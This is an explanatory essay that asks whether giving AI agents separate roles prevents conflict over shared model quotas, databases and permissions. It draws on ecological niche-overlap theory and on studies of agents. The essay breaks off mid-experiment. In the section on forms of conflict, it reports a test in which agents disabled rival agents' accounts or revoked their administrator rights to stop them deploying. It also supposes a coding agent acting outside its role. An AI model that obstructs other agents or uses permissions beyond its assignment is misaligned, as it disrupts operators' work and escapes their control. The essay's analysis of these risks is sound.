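# Does giving AI agents different roles prevent conflict over shared resources?

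## The claim and its terms

Companies that run several AI agents side by side usually give each one its own job, such as writing code, answering customers or compiling reports. Many operators expect this division of labour to prevent conflict because they assume that agents doing different things will not compete for the same computing capacity, data and access rights. The AI company Anthropic presents a version of this idea in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to running several copies of its coding agent, Claude Code, as a team. The company recommends teams for new software features because teammates "can each own a separate piece without stepping on each other".

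Whether the expectation holds depends a good deal on what "role", "resource" and "conflict" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

### Agents and roles

An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts on its environment, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that returns one answer and stops is not an agent in this sense. A multi-agent system is several agents acting in one environment, whether or not they know of each other. Reid and colleagues require that the agents can affect what each other does or knows, and a shared file system that they can read and write is enough. Two running copies of one design count as two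 agents.

Suppose a company runs three agents. The coding agent maintains the company's app. The support agent answers customers and updates their records. The analytics agent reads the records, estimates which customers are likely to leave, and writes a score into each record. All three send requests to a language model through one account, which has one quota. A quota is a fixed limit on how much of a resource a user, an agent or a whole account may use. The agents also share one customer database, which they reach through one login with administrator rights. Three departments set up the agents, and nobody thought of them as a team.

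It is fairly ordinary for AI agents to share resources. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents by design, except in coding tools that hand out subtasks to worker agents. But agents that serve different people in a firm may still use the same documents, calendars and codebases.

A role is the job that an operator gives an agent, stated as what the agent should produce or look after. Role specialization means giving agents different roles, or letting them settle into different roles. The definition of a role leaves out access rights on purpose, and here it departs from an older tradition. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, modelled software agents on the offices of a company and defined a role by its responsibilities, its permissions and its protocols for dealing with other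 roles. The permissions name the resources that the holder of the role may use, and also the limits within which the holder must stay. A role of that kind already has a quota inside it, so the statement that roles prevent conflict comes close to being true by definition. (Their method was in any case "not intended for systems that admit the possibility of true conflict".)

Current products also combine job descriptions with limits on tools. A Claude Code user can define a role such as "security-reviewer" once and reuse it. The definition can include a list of tools, and the software then restricts the agent to those tools. If that agent never damages a file, this may be entirely because of the tool list rather than the job description.

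Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. A function ρ assigns each agent a role, and each role r has a set Ω_r of permissible tasks. The support role and the analytics role might have no tasks in common (Ω_support ∩ Ω_analytics = ∅), but they can still share resources, because tasks that differ in every other respect can draw on the same quota.

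### What the agents share

A shared resource is anything that more than one agent uses or changes. Compute, data and permissions all qualify, but sharing them causes different problems.

Agents use up compute, which providers measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Providers tend to set limits for the customer as a whole, so tokens that the analytics agent uses this minute are unavailable to the support agent. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation has a maximum number of requests and tokens per minute and, on the standard tiers, a monthly spending cap. An organisation that reaches the cap loses access until the first of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. The cap is $500 on the lowest of those tiers. If the analytics agent uses all of it by the 20th, the support agent also stops answering customers. OpenAI also sets its limits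 for organisations and projects, not for individual users, and counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit. An agent that keeps resending a rejected request therefore leaves fewer requests for the others.

Any number of agents can read a customer's record without any of them losing anything, but uncoordinated writes cause damage. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that edit one codebase, distinguishes two cases. In a direct conflict, another agent has changed the file since the writing agent last read it. In a stale dependency, the file is unchanged, but another file the agent relied on has changed.

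Both can happen in the customer database. There is a direct conflict if the analytics agent reads a record, the support agent corrects the customer's address, and the analytics agent then writes the whole record back with a new score and the old address. The coding agent might also rename a column while the analytics agent is writing a query that uses the old name, and the query would then fail although no one changed it.

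Permissions are an unusual resource because exercising an access right does not use it up. Agents can still conflict over permissions because one agent can change what another can do. If the coding agent changes the password of the shared login, the support agent can no longer open any records, even though the database and quota are unchanged.

An agent's permissions also tend to be broader than its assigned work. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) distinguishes technical permission (P), the actions that the platform will not stop, from delegation (D), the actions that the assignment covers. Organisations grant permissions by role and seldom revise them, but they assign work task by task, sometimes by the hour. Actions in P but outside D are possible for the agent but not part of its assigned work. For the analytics agent, they include deleting every customer record.

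### Four forms of conflict

A resource conflict occurs when one agent's use of a shared resource reduces, blocks, overwrites or revokes another's. It takes four main forms.

Contention is the form of conflict in which total demand for a resource exceeds its capacity. If agent i demands d_i(t) of a resource at time t, and the capacity is C, contention occurs when Σ d_i(t) > C. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports an incident in which 11 coding agents shared one account key through a single network proxy. Three failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens, although the provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 in sequence. The researchers estimate that a five-second delay between agents would have prevented the failures. The agents had similar jobs, so the incident doesn't test specialization, but it shows that contention can arise from timing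 alone. Different jobs would help with that only if their demand happened to peak at different times.

The customer's address was lost to overwriting, which often happens without an error message. An agent that exceeds its quota gets an error, but nobody may notice the lost address until a parcel goes to the wrong place.

Blocking means that one agent's use of a resource makes another wait or shuts it out. The usual cause is a lock, a marker that reserves a file or task for one agent until that agent releases it. Locks prevent overwriting, but while the coding agent holds one on the customer table to restructure it, the support agent cannot update any customer's record. Blocking lasts longer when an agent fails to release what it has reserved. Anthropic lists a similar problem among the known limitations of Claude Code teams, where agents may finish a task without marking it as completed,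 which holds up every task that depends on it. If two agents each hold a lock the other needs, both will wait forever, which programmers call deadlock.

Deliberate obstruction means that an agent acts in order to stop another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three agents were each told to move the same program into a different programming language. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by disabling the others' accounts or revoking their administrator rights. "Deliberate" refers here to what the agents wrote down. In its reasoning, one agent considered revoking the others' rights because this "would stop them from deploying".

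The same event can be blocking or obstruction, depending on the agent's purpose. If the support agent's login stops working because the coding agent changed the password, that is blocking if the change was part of a routine security clean-up, but obstruction if it was meant to keep the support agent away from the table. The remedies also differ, since a larger quota ends contention but does not restore the login.

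### The argument in four premises

The expectation that different roles prevent conflict rests on an argument which operators seldom spell out. It has four premises:

1. Agents with different roles need different resources.
2. The less two agents' needs overlap, the less the agents conflict.
3. Agents keep to their roles.
4. The boundaries between roles leave nothing on which two agents both have a claim.

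If all four held without exception, no two agents would ever reach for the same thing. But each can fail while the others stand.

The three agents in the company have partly different needs. Only the coding agent needs the source code, but all three need the model, so the first premise is false for compute. Overlapping needs also do not necessarily cause conflict, because two agents with identical needs do each other no harm while there is enough capacity for both.

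An agent's job description doesn't force it to keep to its role. The coding agent, asked to repair the page that displays the scores, might instead change the scores in the database because that is quicker. Huang and colleagues list this kind of drift as a risk they call "role stability under incentive pressure", which covers cases where shared rewards and penalties for idleness draw agents away from their assigned jobs.

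Boundaries between roles can fail even when every agent behaves perfectly. Suppose a support agent handles refunds and an analytics agent keeps revenue figures accurate. When a customer asks for a refund, both agents have a good claim to the field that records whether the payment stands. Somebody has to decide which agent controls that field, because telling each agent to do its job more carefully will not settle the question. The same problem occurs with code. Liu and colleagues built a system in which a manager agent assigns each worker a separate set of files. They state that this "reduces but does not eliminate conflicts", because a worker may still read or edit files outside its set, such as a utility that several parts of the program use.

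The second premise is also only that less overlap means less conflict, yet operators often conclude from it that there will be no conflict. That would follow only if the agents' needs did not overlap at all or capacity never ran short. Some providers do not count on either. In *Multi-agent orchestration*, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that customers add an arbiter (a person, agent or rule with authority to settle competing claims) even to systems whose agents are already specialized. Without one, AWS expects deadlocks and inconsistent outcomes when agents contend for the same resource.

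### Two thought experiments

Suppose the support agent and the analytics agent share only the quota, with separate databases, separate logins and no task in common. The quota is 40,000 input tokens a minute, a figure Anthropic uses in one of its examples. If the support agent needs 15,000 tokens in a busy minute and the analytics agent needs 30,000, the total of 45,000 exceeds the quota and some requests fail.

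Making the two job descriptions more distinct changes nothing unless it happens to reduce one agent's token use, so different roles are not sufficient to prevent conflict. A cap would protect the support agent. The company could put the two agents in separate workspaces, which are subdivisions of the account for which Anthropic lets customers set lower limits, and hold the analytics agent to 25,000 tokens a minute. The support agent would then have its 15,000, and the report would arrive a little later. The same cap would work for two agents with the same role.

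Two copies of the coding agent with the same model, instructions and task have completely overlapping needs. If each has a private copy of the shared files and a quota twice as large as it can use, neither can slow the other down, overwrite its work or lock it out. Different roles are therefore not necessary to prevent conflict either.

The second case holds only if the company keeps one result and discards the other. If it wants to combine them, it may face a merge conflict, in which two sets of changes to the same files cannot be combined automatically. Liu and colleagues make this objection to private copies in general. The copies prevent interference during editing but postpone all of it until the merge, when the agents may already have committed to incompatible designs. Clashes in the text are easy to spot, but it is harder to catch two versions that each work alone and break when combined.

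The remaining question is how much different roles reduce conflict, for which resources, and under what conditions. The answer may well be different for a model quota than for a customer table. A fair comparison changes only the roles, but operators often introduce roles together with other measures, which makes their effect easy to misjudge. If a company introduces specialized agents, separate quotas and separate logins in the same week and sees few conflicts the following month, it cannot tell which of the three changes was responsible.

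Ecology and the study of firms are useful here because both have worked on this question for much longer. Ecologists study species that live off the same supplies with no manager to divide them. Their measure of niche overlap, the degree to which two species use the same resources in the same proportions, offers a way to quantify the first two premises. Research on disputes between departments is relevant to the other two because departments, like agents, have stated jobs, boundaries and superiors. Neither comparison is exact. An operator can change an agent's needs with a new instruction, which nobody can do to a species. Reid and colleagues think that firms' practices, such as minimal permissions and separation of duties, extend naturally to agents, but they note that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can step in, that copies of one design can all fail in the same way,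 and that the threat of dismissal does not work on an agent.

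## Niche overlap in ecology

A species' niche is the set of conditions and resources it needs and the way it uses them. A songbird's niche includes the climate it can tolerate, the insects it eats, the height at which it hunts them and the kind of hole it nests in. Two species can share one part of their niches and differ in another, much as the three agents in the company all need the model but only one needs the source code.

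Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species competing for the same limited resource cannot both persist at constant numbers, because even a slight advantage lets one eventually displace the other. The biologist Garrett Hardin shortened this in 1960 to "complete competitors cannot coexist". Textbooks usually credit the principle to the Russian biologist Georgy Gause, whose experiments in the 1930s became the standard illustration, though he never stated it in that form.

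Gause grew two single-celled organisms, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in the same culture, with fresh water every day and a constant supply of food. *P. caudatum* did better at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and drove it extinct. When he paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, both survived, though each reached lower numbers than it did alone. *P. bursaria* fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube, while *P. caudatum* ate bacteria in the water above.

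In 1958, Robert MacArthur reported that five warbler species that had looked like an exception fed mostly in different parts of the trees. These small insect-eating birds were similar in size and diet and lived in the same conifer forests of New England. MacArthur divided the trees into zones by height and distance from the trunk, and timed how long the birds fed in each zone. The Cape May warbler, for example, fed mostly near the top, and the myrtle warbler spent much more of its time lower down.

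Gause's experiments give stronger evidence about conflict than MacArthur's observations do, because Gause could compare how each species grew alone and with another species. MacArthur's observations fit the idea that the five warbler species coexist because they feed in different places. But because he didn't remove any birds, they don't show how much the species still harm one another.

### Measuring overlap

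The American ecologist Thomas Schoener introduced a simple measure of overlap in 1968, in work on Caribbean lizards:

O = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is resource i's share of the first species' total resource use, and qᵢ is its share of the second's. O is 0 if the species share no resources and 1 if they use every resource in the same proportions.

Suppose one warbler spends 60% of its feeding time at the top of the tree, 30% in the middle and 10% at the bottom, and another spends 10%, 30% and 60% in the same zones. The differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so their overlap is O = 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. The same calculation works for AI agents if tokens, files and tools replace the tree zones.

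The index compares only proportions. A flock of a thousand birds and a single pair get the same score if they divide their time in the same way, and the formula doesn't include the number of insects in the tree. A high O therefore shows that two species use the same resources, but ecologists need further evidence to determine whether either species runs short of them.

### When two species can both persist

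Ecologists usually study the harm itself with the Lotka–Volterra model, which describes how the numbers of two species change when each holds back its own growth and the other's. Adler, Smull and colleagues (2018), in *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*, write it as follows:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when uncrowded. The coefficient α₁₁ measures self-limitation, which is how much each member of species 1 slows the growth of species 1. The coefficient α₁₂ measures a cross-effect, which is how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1. Without species 2, species 1 levels off at 1/α₁₁.

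To find out whether two species can both persist, ecologists ask whether each could recover after almost dying out. If species 2 lives alone, its population is 1/α₂₂. A small population of species 1 then grows at the rate r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. Species 1 can therefore recover if species 2 limits its own growth more than it limits the growth of species 1. For species 2 to recover as well, α₂₁ must be smaller than α₁₁.

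Peter Chesson, an ecologist whose work shaped much of the modern theory, rewrote these two requirements in terms of niche overlap and competitive strength. He measured overlap as

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

which compares the effects between species with the effects within them. Competitive strength enters as the fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂. In this model it equals √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₁α₁₂), so it compares how strongly crowding holds back species 2 with how strongly it holds back species 1. Both species persist if

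ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

The range between the two limits is wide when ρ is small, so a weaker competitor can survive next to a stronger one. The range narrows as ρ approaches 1, until only almost equal competitors can coexist.

Take two equally matched species with self-limitation of 1 and cross-effects of 0.5. Then ρ = √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 and the fitness ratio is 1, which lies between 0.5 and 2, so both persist. Their numbers stop changing when

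N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1 and 0.5N₁ + N₂ = 1,

and the solution is N₁ = N₂ = ⅔. Each species would have reached 1 alone. They coexist stably, and the presence of the other costs each of them a third of its numbers.

Reducing the overlap reduces the loss. With cross-effects of 0.25, each species reaches 80% of the population it would reach alone, and with cross-effects of 0.1 it reaches 91%. This is good support for the second premise of the argument about agents, that less overlap means less conflict. But some loss remains unless the cross-effects are zero, so seeing specialized agents all working is better evidence of coexistence than of an absence of conflict.

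Low overlap also doesn't always protect a weak competitor. Suppose both self-limitations stay at 1, but each member of species 2 limits species 1 by 1.2, while each member of species 1 limits species 2 by only 0.2. Overlap is now slightly lower than before, at √(1.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.49. The fitness ratio is √(0.2/1.2) ≈ 0.41, which is below the lower limit, so species 2 drives species 1 out. Average fitness is hard to measure in the field, and *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* describes it as easier to define in models.

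That work uses a model of MacArthur's in which several animal species eat the same living resources. The model is useful here because it connects ρ to what the animals actually consume. If species 1 captures resource i at rate cᵢ and species 2 captures it at rate dᵢ, then

ρ = Σ wᵢcᵢdᵢ / √(Σ wᵢcᵢ² × Σ wᵢdᵢ²).

The weight wᵢ is larger for a resource that is worth more to its consumers and smaller for one that replaces itself quickly, so sharing a resource that grows back overnight adds very little to competition.

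In the earlier example of the two warblers, changing the weights changes ρ considerably. We can use the birds' time shares as capture rates. If all three zones are equally valuable and their insects recover equally fast, ρ is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46, which is close to Schoener's O of 0.5. If the insects in the middle zone instead recover ten times more slowly, ρ rises to 1.02/1.27, or about 0.80, while O stays at 0.5 because the birds' behavior hasn't changed. An overall overlap score can therefore understate how strongly two species compete for a scarce resource.

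### What the field evidence shows

Ecologists disagreed for decades about how much competition there is in nature. *The Controversy over Interspecific Competition* (Schoener, 1982) describes two articles that appeared months apart in the same journal and seemed to contradict each other completely. In one, John Wiens argued that substantial competition between many species is intermittent and perhaps rare.

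Two reviews of field experiments followed in 1983. In these experiments, researchers typically remove one species from some plots, or add more of it, and compare how the other species fare there and in untouched plots. Schoener collected 164 studies and found competition between species in about 90% of them. Of the roughly 390 species studied, 76% suffered from competition at least some of the time. Joseph Connell used a narrower sample of 72 studies, covering 215 species and 527 experiments. He found competition in most of the studies and more than half of the species, but in only about 40% of the experiments.

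The reviews disagree less than their headline figures suggest. A study counts as positive if any of its experiments finds competition, so the share of positive studies is bound to be higher than the share of positive experiments. Researchers also tend to pick species they expect to compete, and journals may prefer positive results, so all of these figures are probably too high for species in general. They still show that competition between species is common but often absent.

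Neither review settled how competition between species compares with competition within them, which is the comparison ρ expresses. Adler and colleagues searched 5,433 publications for plant studies that had estimated both, and only 39 studies qualified. In 67% of the species pairs, plants competed both within and between species, and in those pairs competition within species was on average four to five times as strong. In most of the remaining pairs, plants competed with their own species but helped the other, an effect called facilitation.

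Among the 136 pairs for which ρ itself could be calculated, the mean was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.42, and 77% of the values were below 1. Even at that low mean overlap, two equally matched species would each reach only about 83% of the numbers they would reach alone.

The estimate depends a lot on how researchers obtained the data. In studies that manipulated plant density, mean niche overlap (ρ) was 0.37, clearly higher than in studies that only observed existing vegetation. A separate experiment on 97 pairs of Californian annual plants gave a mean of 0.85. Adler and colleagues also could not weight estimates by their precision, because many studies did not report uncertainty. Most of their data came from locally common species.

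A later analysis, *Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance*, compared plants growing in clumps of their own species with plants growing in random mixtures. If plants always competed most strongly with their own species, they should have done worse in clumps. Some species did worse and others did better, and the average difference was not distinguishable from zero. The analysis concluded that competition between species is sometimes comparable to competition within them. It suggested that its result may differ from earlier findings partly because its statistical method accounted for the reliability of each observation.

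Competition may itself have produced the low overlap seen in established vegetation. Connell (1980) used the phrase "ghost of competition past" for the idea that today's neighbours may compete little because the pairs that competed hard no longer live together. Tuck and colleagues (2018) describe an ongoing version, in which competition pushes each species into the places where it competes best, so measurements in an undisturbed field show little competition between species. If researchers remove one species, the others spread into its space and gain more than a model built from those measurements predicts.

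Adler (2018), in *Weak interspecific interactions in a sagebrush steppe*, tested an earlier model's prediction that each of four dominant species would gain little if the others were removed. The model had shown surprisingly weak competition between them. Adler removed all the perennial grasses from some plots and the dominant shrub from others, and the results conflicted with the earlier observations.

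The same problem could affect a company that checks its logs and finds that its agents rarely touch the same files. The agents may have separate needs, or the support agent may have stopped using a table because the coding agent keeps locking it.

In 2009 Jonathan Levine and Janneke HilleRisLambers reported a more direct test of niche differences. They sowed every plot with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided evenly among ten species of annual plants from California. In the control plots, they collected the seeds the plants produced and sowed the next year's plot in the same proportions, again at 15 grams per square metre. In the other plots, they removed the effect of niche differences by calculation. They measured how each species survived and reproduced, worked out how fast its population would have grown if every species had limited its competitors exactly as much as itself, and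 sowed the next year's seed according to those growth rates.

After two generations, Shannon diversity was more than 50% higher in the control plots. This measure rises with the number of species and with how evenly the plants are spread among them. In projections without niche differences, one species, a sage, would make up 99.9% of the vegetation in 15 years by one method of calculation and in 29 by another. In a further experiment, species grew faster when they were rare, as the theory predicts if each species competes mainly with itself.

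This is strong evidence that niche differences matter, because the experiment changed them while keeping the species and the total amount of seed the same. But Levine and HilleRisLambers measured whether species persisted, which does not show how much each plant lost to its neighbours. The control plants still had to compete for the same ground.

### Overlap on a plentiful resource

Species can have highly overlapping niches without competing. In a 1971 paper on measuring niches, Robert Colwell and Douglas Futuyma warned ecologists not to treat overlap as proof of competition. Two species may eat the same seeds because the seeds are so plentiful that neither species would gain by switching to another food.

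Suppose two species of heron eat only fish from one lake. Each species eats 50 fish a day, and the lake replaces 1,000 a day. Schoener's index of their overlap is 1, the highest possible value, and no heron goes hungry. A drought then cuts the replacement to 80 fish a day. The two species together want 100, so they now compete, although their overlap hasn't changed.

In the Lotka–Volterra model, a species also has little effect on its competitors when something other than food keeps it rare. The amount by which species 2 slows the growth of species 1 is proportional to α₁₂N₂, the effect of each competitor multiplied by the number of competitors. If predators hold species 2 at 2% of the numbers it could otherwise reach, it slows the growth of species 1 by only 2%, even if each of its members has as much effect as an additional member of species 1.

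The diets of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos Islands overlap a great deal, and competition appears to harm the birds only under extreme conditions. Wiens described this kind of intermittent competition. A short study can miss it, because an ecologist who visits in a good year may find no competition between two species that compete intensely for seeds in a bad one.

The second premise, that less overlap reduces conflict over a resource, therefore applies only if the resource is scarce at least some of the time. If it is never scarce, there is no conflict for separate niches to prevent.

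### Nutrients that every species needs

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out a problem for the principle of competitive exclusion that became known as the paradox of the plankton. The microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas all live on light and a few dissolved minerals, in water that looks much the same throughout. According to the principle, a few species should outcompete the rest, but dozens live together.

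Hutchinson argued that conditions change too quickly for any species to displace the others. A species with an advantage in cold spring water may lose it by summer. Later ecologists added other explanations, including patchy water and predators. The paradox therefore does not refute the principle, which assumes constant conditions, but it does show that species can coexist for a long time while needing exactly the same resources.

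The plankton also show that separate niches can't always prevent competition. Algae and land plants all need nitrogen and phosphorus, however else they differ, and extra nitrogen can't make up for missing phosphorus. A tall plant that flowers in April and a creeping one that flowers in August still draw on the same phosphorus. Their differences in height and season reduce competition only if they change where, when or how much each plant takes up.

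David Tilman predicted the outcome of such competition from how low a nutrient can fall before a species can no longer maintain itself. When a single nutrient limits every species and they have no way to divide it up, the species that can survive on the lowest level draws the nutrient down until the others starve. Two species can persist on two nutrients if each runs short of a different one. Tilman tested two freshwater algae, *Asterionella* and *Cyclotella*, on phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate was scarce, *Cyclotella* won when silicate was scarce, and both persisted at ratios in between.

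Plants can also divide one essential resource by depth or season. The ten species in Levine and HilleRisLambers's experiment all needed water, but their rooting depths ranged from 50 to 169 centimetres. One species had shed half its seed by mid-April, another only by late August. The experiment measured the combined effect of all such differences, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from roots or timing.

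For agents, the closest counterpart to phosphorus is the language model. Having the analytics agent work at night could help the agents, as a difference in timing may help the plants. The company would have to schedule this separately, because an analyst's job description doesn't specify working hours.

### Species that defend territory against each other

The competitors described so far harm one another by using up shared resources, which ecologists call exploitation. In interference, one animal acts directly against another by chasing it off or keeping it out. The difference resembles that between AI agents contending for the same resource and agents deliberately obstructing one another.

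Songbirds commonly defend territory against their own species, and some also defend it against other species. Biologists long thought that defence against other species was rare and mostly a mistake, made when a stranger looked or sounded like a rival of the bird's own species. Drury, Cowen and Grether (2020), in *Competition and hybridization drive interspecific territoriality in birds*, searched the literature on North American perching birds for repeated reports of attacks, chases and displays between species. They found 81 pairs of species that defend territory against each other, involving 104 species, or 32.3% of the perching birds in the region.

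The researchers then asked what separates these pairs from others. Their statistical model covered 1,616 pairs, 79 of them territorial, and took account of how closely the species are related. Four things predicted territorial conflict across the whole sample:

- Both species often breed in the same places, which the researchers measured by how often surveyors recorded them at the same stops along a route.
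- The two species have similar body weights, a common sign that they live in similar ways.
- Both nest in tree holes that they do not dig themselves, and such holes are often in short supply.
- The two species sometimes interbreed.

Overlap in how the birds search for food was also associated with these fights once the team excluded two nest-raiding species, which other birds may attack to protect their eggs. Whether the habitat was simple or complex made no difference, contrary to an older theory that such fights persist only where species have no room to develop separate niches.

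Most of this evidence supports the second premise. Birds that share places and nest holes fight more, and nest holes are in short supply, which fits the condition that the shared resource must be scarce. *Heterospecific territorial defense in tit species varies according to breeding habitat overlap*, a study of small woodland birds, also links defence against other species to shared breeding habitat.

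Some of the results, though, have little to do with overlapping needs for food or space. Species that interbreed tended to be territorial even when they seldom bred in the same places, perhaps because they were competing for mates. Birds of the same family were more likely to defend territory against each other if they had similar plumage, and birds of different families if they had similar songs. Cowen, Drury and Grether (2020), in *Multiple routes to interspecific territoriality in sister species*, concluded that some of these conflicts come from misdirected aggression and others evolved as responses to competition for resources. An animal can evidently attack another over a resource that the other doesn't need.

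Fighting can also create a separation that an observer later mistakes for peaceful division. Drury and colleagues point out that territorial defence divides space between species, which weakens the pressure on them to become different in other ways. If two birds attack each other at the border between their territories, they may use entirely different trees and so have a spatial overlap near zero.

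These are correlations drawn from published reports. Drury and colleagues had to assume that field workers would have reported any aggression they saw between other species at the same sites. The records were too sparse to show how often or how fiercely most pairs fight, or which species usually wins. Bewick's wrens and house wrens defend separate territories in many places, but one study found that their territories overlapped widely with little aggression, so whether two species fight may vary from place to place.

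### Where the comparison breaks down

Niches arise by selection and extinction. A species that competes badly leaves fewer offspring, and over many generations it changes, moves or disappears. Ecologists measure low overlap in old vegetation partly because poor competitors are no longer there.

Nobody sorts AI agents in this way before a company runs them together, so they resemble a newly sown experimental plot more than an old meadow. Adler and colleagues suggest that experiments may show more competition between species because they bring together strong competitors that would already have separated in nature. An operator who is reassured by ecology should probably look at the higher experimental values of ρ, and treat even those only as a warning, since they measure plant growth, not token use.

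An operator can also make changes that natural selection cannot. The company can give the analytics agent a new role in an afternoon, move its work to the night or buy a larger quota, whereas a finch cannot change its bill in a dry year. This flexibility also makes the separation between agents less secure than the separation between plants with different root depths, because a new instruction can send the analytics agent into the support agent's tables within minutes.

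Extinction has no good counterpart among AI agents either. When *P. aurelia* drove out *P. caudatum*, their competition ended. If the analytics agent uses up the quota and the support agent fails, the company will restart the support agent with the same needs and quota, and the two will compete again.

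## Whether different roles need different compute

Agents compete over the resources they use, but operators define roles by what each agent should produce. The first premise, that agents with different roles need different resources, is therefore true only to the extent that an agent's job determines which resources it uses. This is often the case for a customer database, but much less so for the model, which all three of the company's agents need.

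### The overlap between two jobs

Suppose the company adds up what it spends on two of its agents. For the coding agent, 60% goes on the model quota, 30% on build machines (the servers that compile and test its code) and 10% on the code repository. For the support agent, 70% goes on the model quota and 30% on the customer database. Schoener's index, which compares the shares, gives

O = 1 − ½ (|0.6 − 0.7| + |0.3 − 0| + |0 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0|) = 0.6.

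The two agents have no task in common, and the model is the only one of the four resources that both use. That alone makes them overlap more than the two warblers that fed in different parts of the tree.

More distinct job descriptions would not help much. If the coding agent gave up the repository and spent that 10% on build machines, O would still be 0.6. A second model would make a bigger difference. Providers limit each model separately, according to *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), a study of scheduling for mixed groups of agents. If the company moves the support agent to a smaller model with its own limit, the agents no longer share a resource and O falls to 0, although both jobs are exactly what they were. (A monthly spending cap on the whole account would still connect them.)

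The company can't tell from the overlap alone whether the agents will interfere with each other. Suppose the quota is 100 units a minute. In a quiet minute, the coding agent needs 40 units and the support agent needs 30, which leaves 30 to spare. In a busy minute, both do twice as much of everything, so O stays at 0.6, but they now need 80 and 60 units, and 40 units' worth of requests must wait or fail.

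Capacity had the same effect in a simulation from *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). Each agent decided independently whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing how much there was or how many rivals it had. When the resource was abundant, overload fell to almost zero.

To predict contention, the company needs to know each resource's capacity and the peak combined demand for it, and a list of roles includes neither.

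### What running agents consume

Measurements of running agents support the first premise in part. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, compared three kinds of agent on one machine with 24 virtual processor cores. One kind answered questions from a local store of Wikipedia passages, another searched the web, and the third wrote and repaired code. Their use of the machine differed a great deal:

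| Job | Share of time spent running local tools | Average processor use | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from local documents | 62% | 86% | up to 98 GB |
| Web search | 10.5% | 14% | about 13 GB |
| Coding | 39% | 22% | 2 to 73 MB |

The researchers then raised the request rate from 0.5 to 6 per second. Document agents took 10 to 13 times as long to answer because they ran out of processor capacity. Search agents took at most 1.5 times as long, since they spend most of their time waiting for replies from elsewhere. Running one agent of each kind on a machine should therefore cause less contention for processors than running two document agents.

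But agents with the same job also differed in the compute they needed. Choi and colleagues tested coding agents on three sets of tasks. On short functions, agents took 6.4 times as long under the heavier load, mainly because they had almost saturated the disk even under the lightest one. On repairs to large codebases, they took 2.4 times as long and were short of processor capacity. On programming puzzles, there was no noticeable delay. All three jobs would be described as "coding", but the first would need a faster disk, the second would need more cores, and the third would need no change to the machine.

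In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences among coding agents. Across 144 runs, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB, depending on the commands the agent ran. Commands in a medical imaging project peaked at about 4 GB, while those in a video streaming project peaked at 291 MB. Needs also varied between attempts at the same task, which took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs.

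Choi and colleagues recorded much lower memory peaks for coding, at no more than 156 MB. Part of the gap arises because Zheng and colleagues included the agent's own software, which takes about 185 MB before it runs any command, while Choi and colleagues measured only the tools. The projects also differed. Knowing that an agent writes code is therefore a poor guide to how much memory to buy for it.

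Neither study measured competition for the model itself. Choi and colleagues recorded the model's answers once and replayed them with their original delays, so that every test would follow the same steps. This makes the comparison of processors and disks cleaner, but it also means their agents could never exhaust a shared model quota. The agents had all used the same model, so the experiment excluded the resource on which they overlapped most.

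The study shows that relieving one shortage can worsen another. With two cores, the coding agents hit their processor limit in 78% of the intervals checked. Making the model's replies three times slower reduced this to 41%, because fewer agents were running their tools at the same time. An operator who buys faster replies to end a queue for the model may therefore create one for the processors.

### Five services on one server

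Huang and colleagues tested agents whose products could hardly be more different. Five agents produced images, text, video, code and voice recordings on a server with 20 units of compute per round. (The unit was the teraflops, a trillion calculations per second.) In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to 20 or less, each agent got what it had asked for. If they came to more, the server throttled everyone, which means that it cut their allocations. An agent that requested P′ᵢ then received

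Pᵢ = P′ᵢ × (20 / ΣP′)²,

where ΣP′ is the sum of all five requests.

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If all five ask for 8, the total is 40 and each gets 8 × (20/40)² = 2. The server then delivers only 10 of its 20 units, because the formula squares the ratio of capacity to demand.

Each agent's score rose with the compute it received, and an agent always gets more in the current round by asking for more, up to the limit of 8 units, whatever the others do. For example, if four agents ask for 4 units each and the fifth asks for 8, throttling leaves the fifth with about 5.6 units and the others with about 2.8 each. An agent that asks for less than the rest combined gains more from a larger request than it loses to the extra throttling. This is always the case once throttling begins, because the other four must then be asking for more than 12 units between them. Five agents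 that cared only about the current round would therefore all ask for 8 and end up with half the compute they could have had. These incentives are the same whether the agents make videos or voice recordings.

Huang and colleagues did not tell the agents to be purely selfish. They compared three prompts, which differed only in how they ranked two goals:

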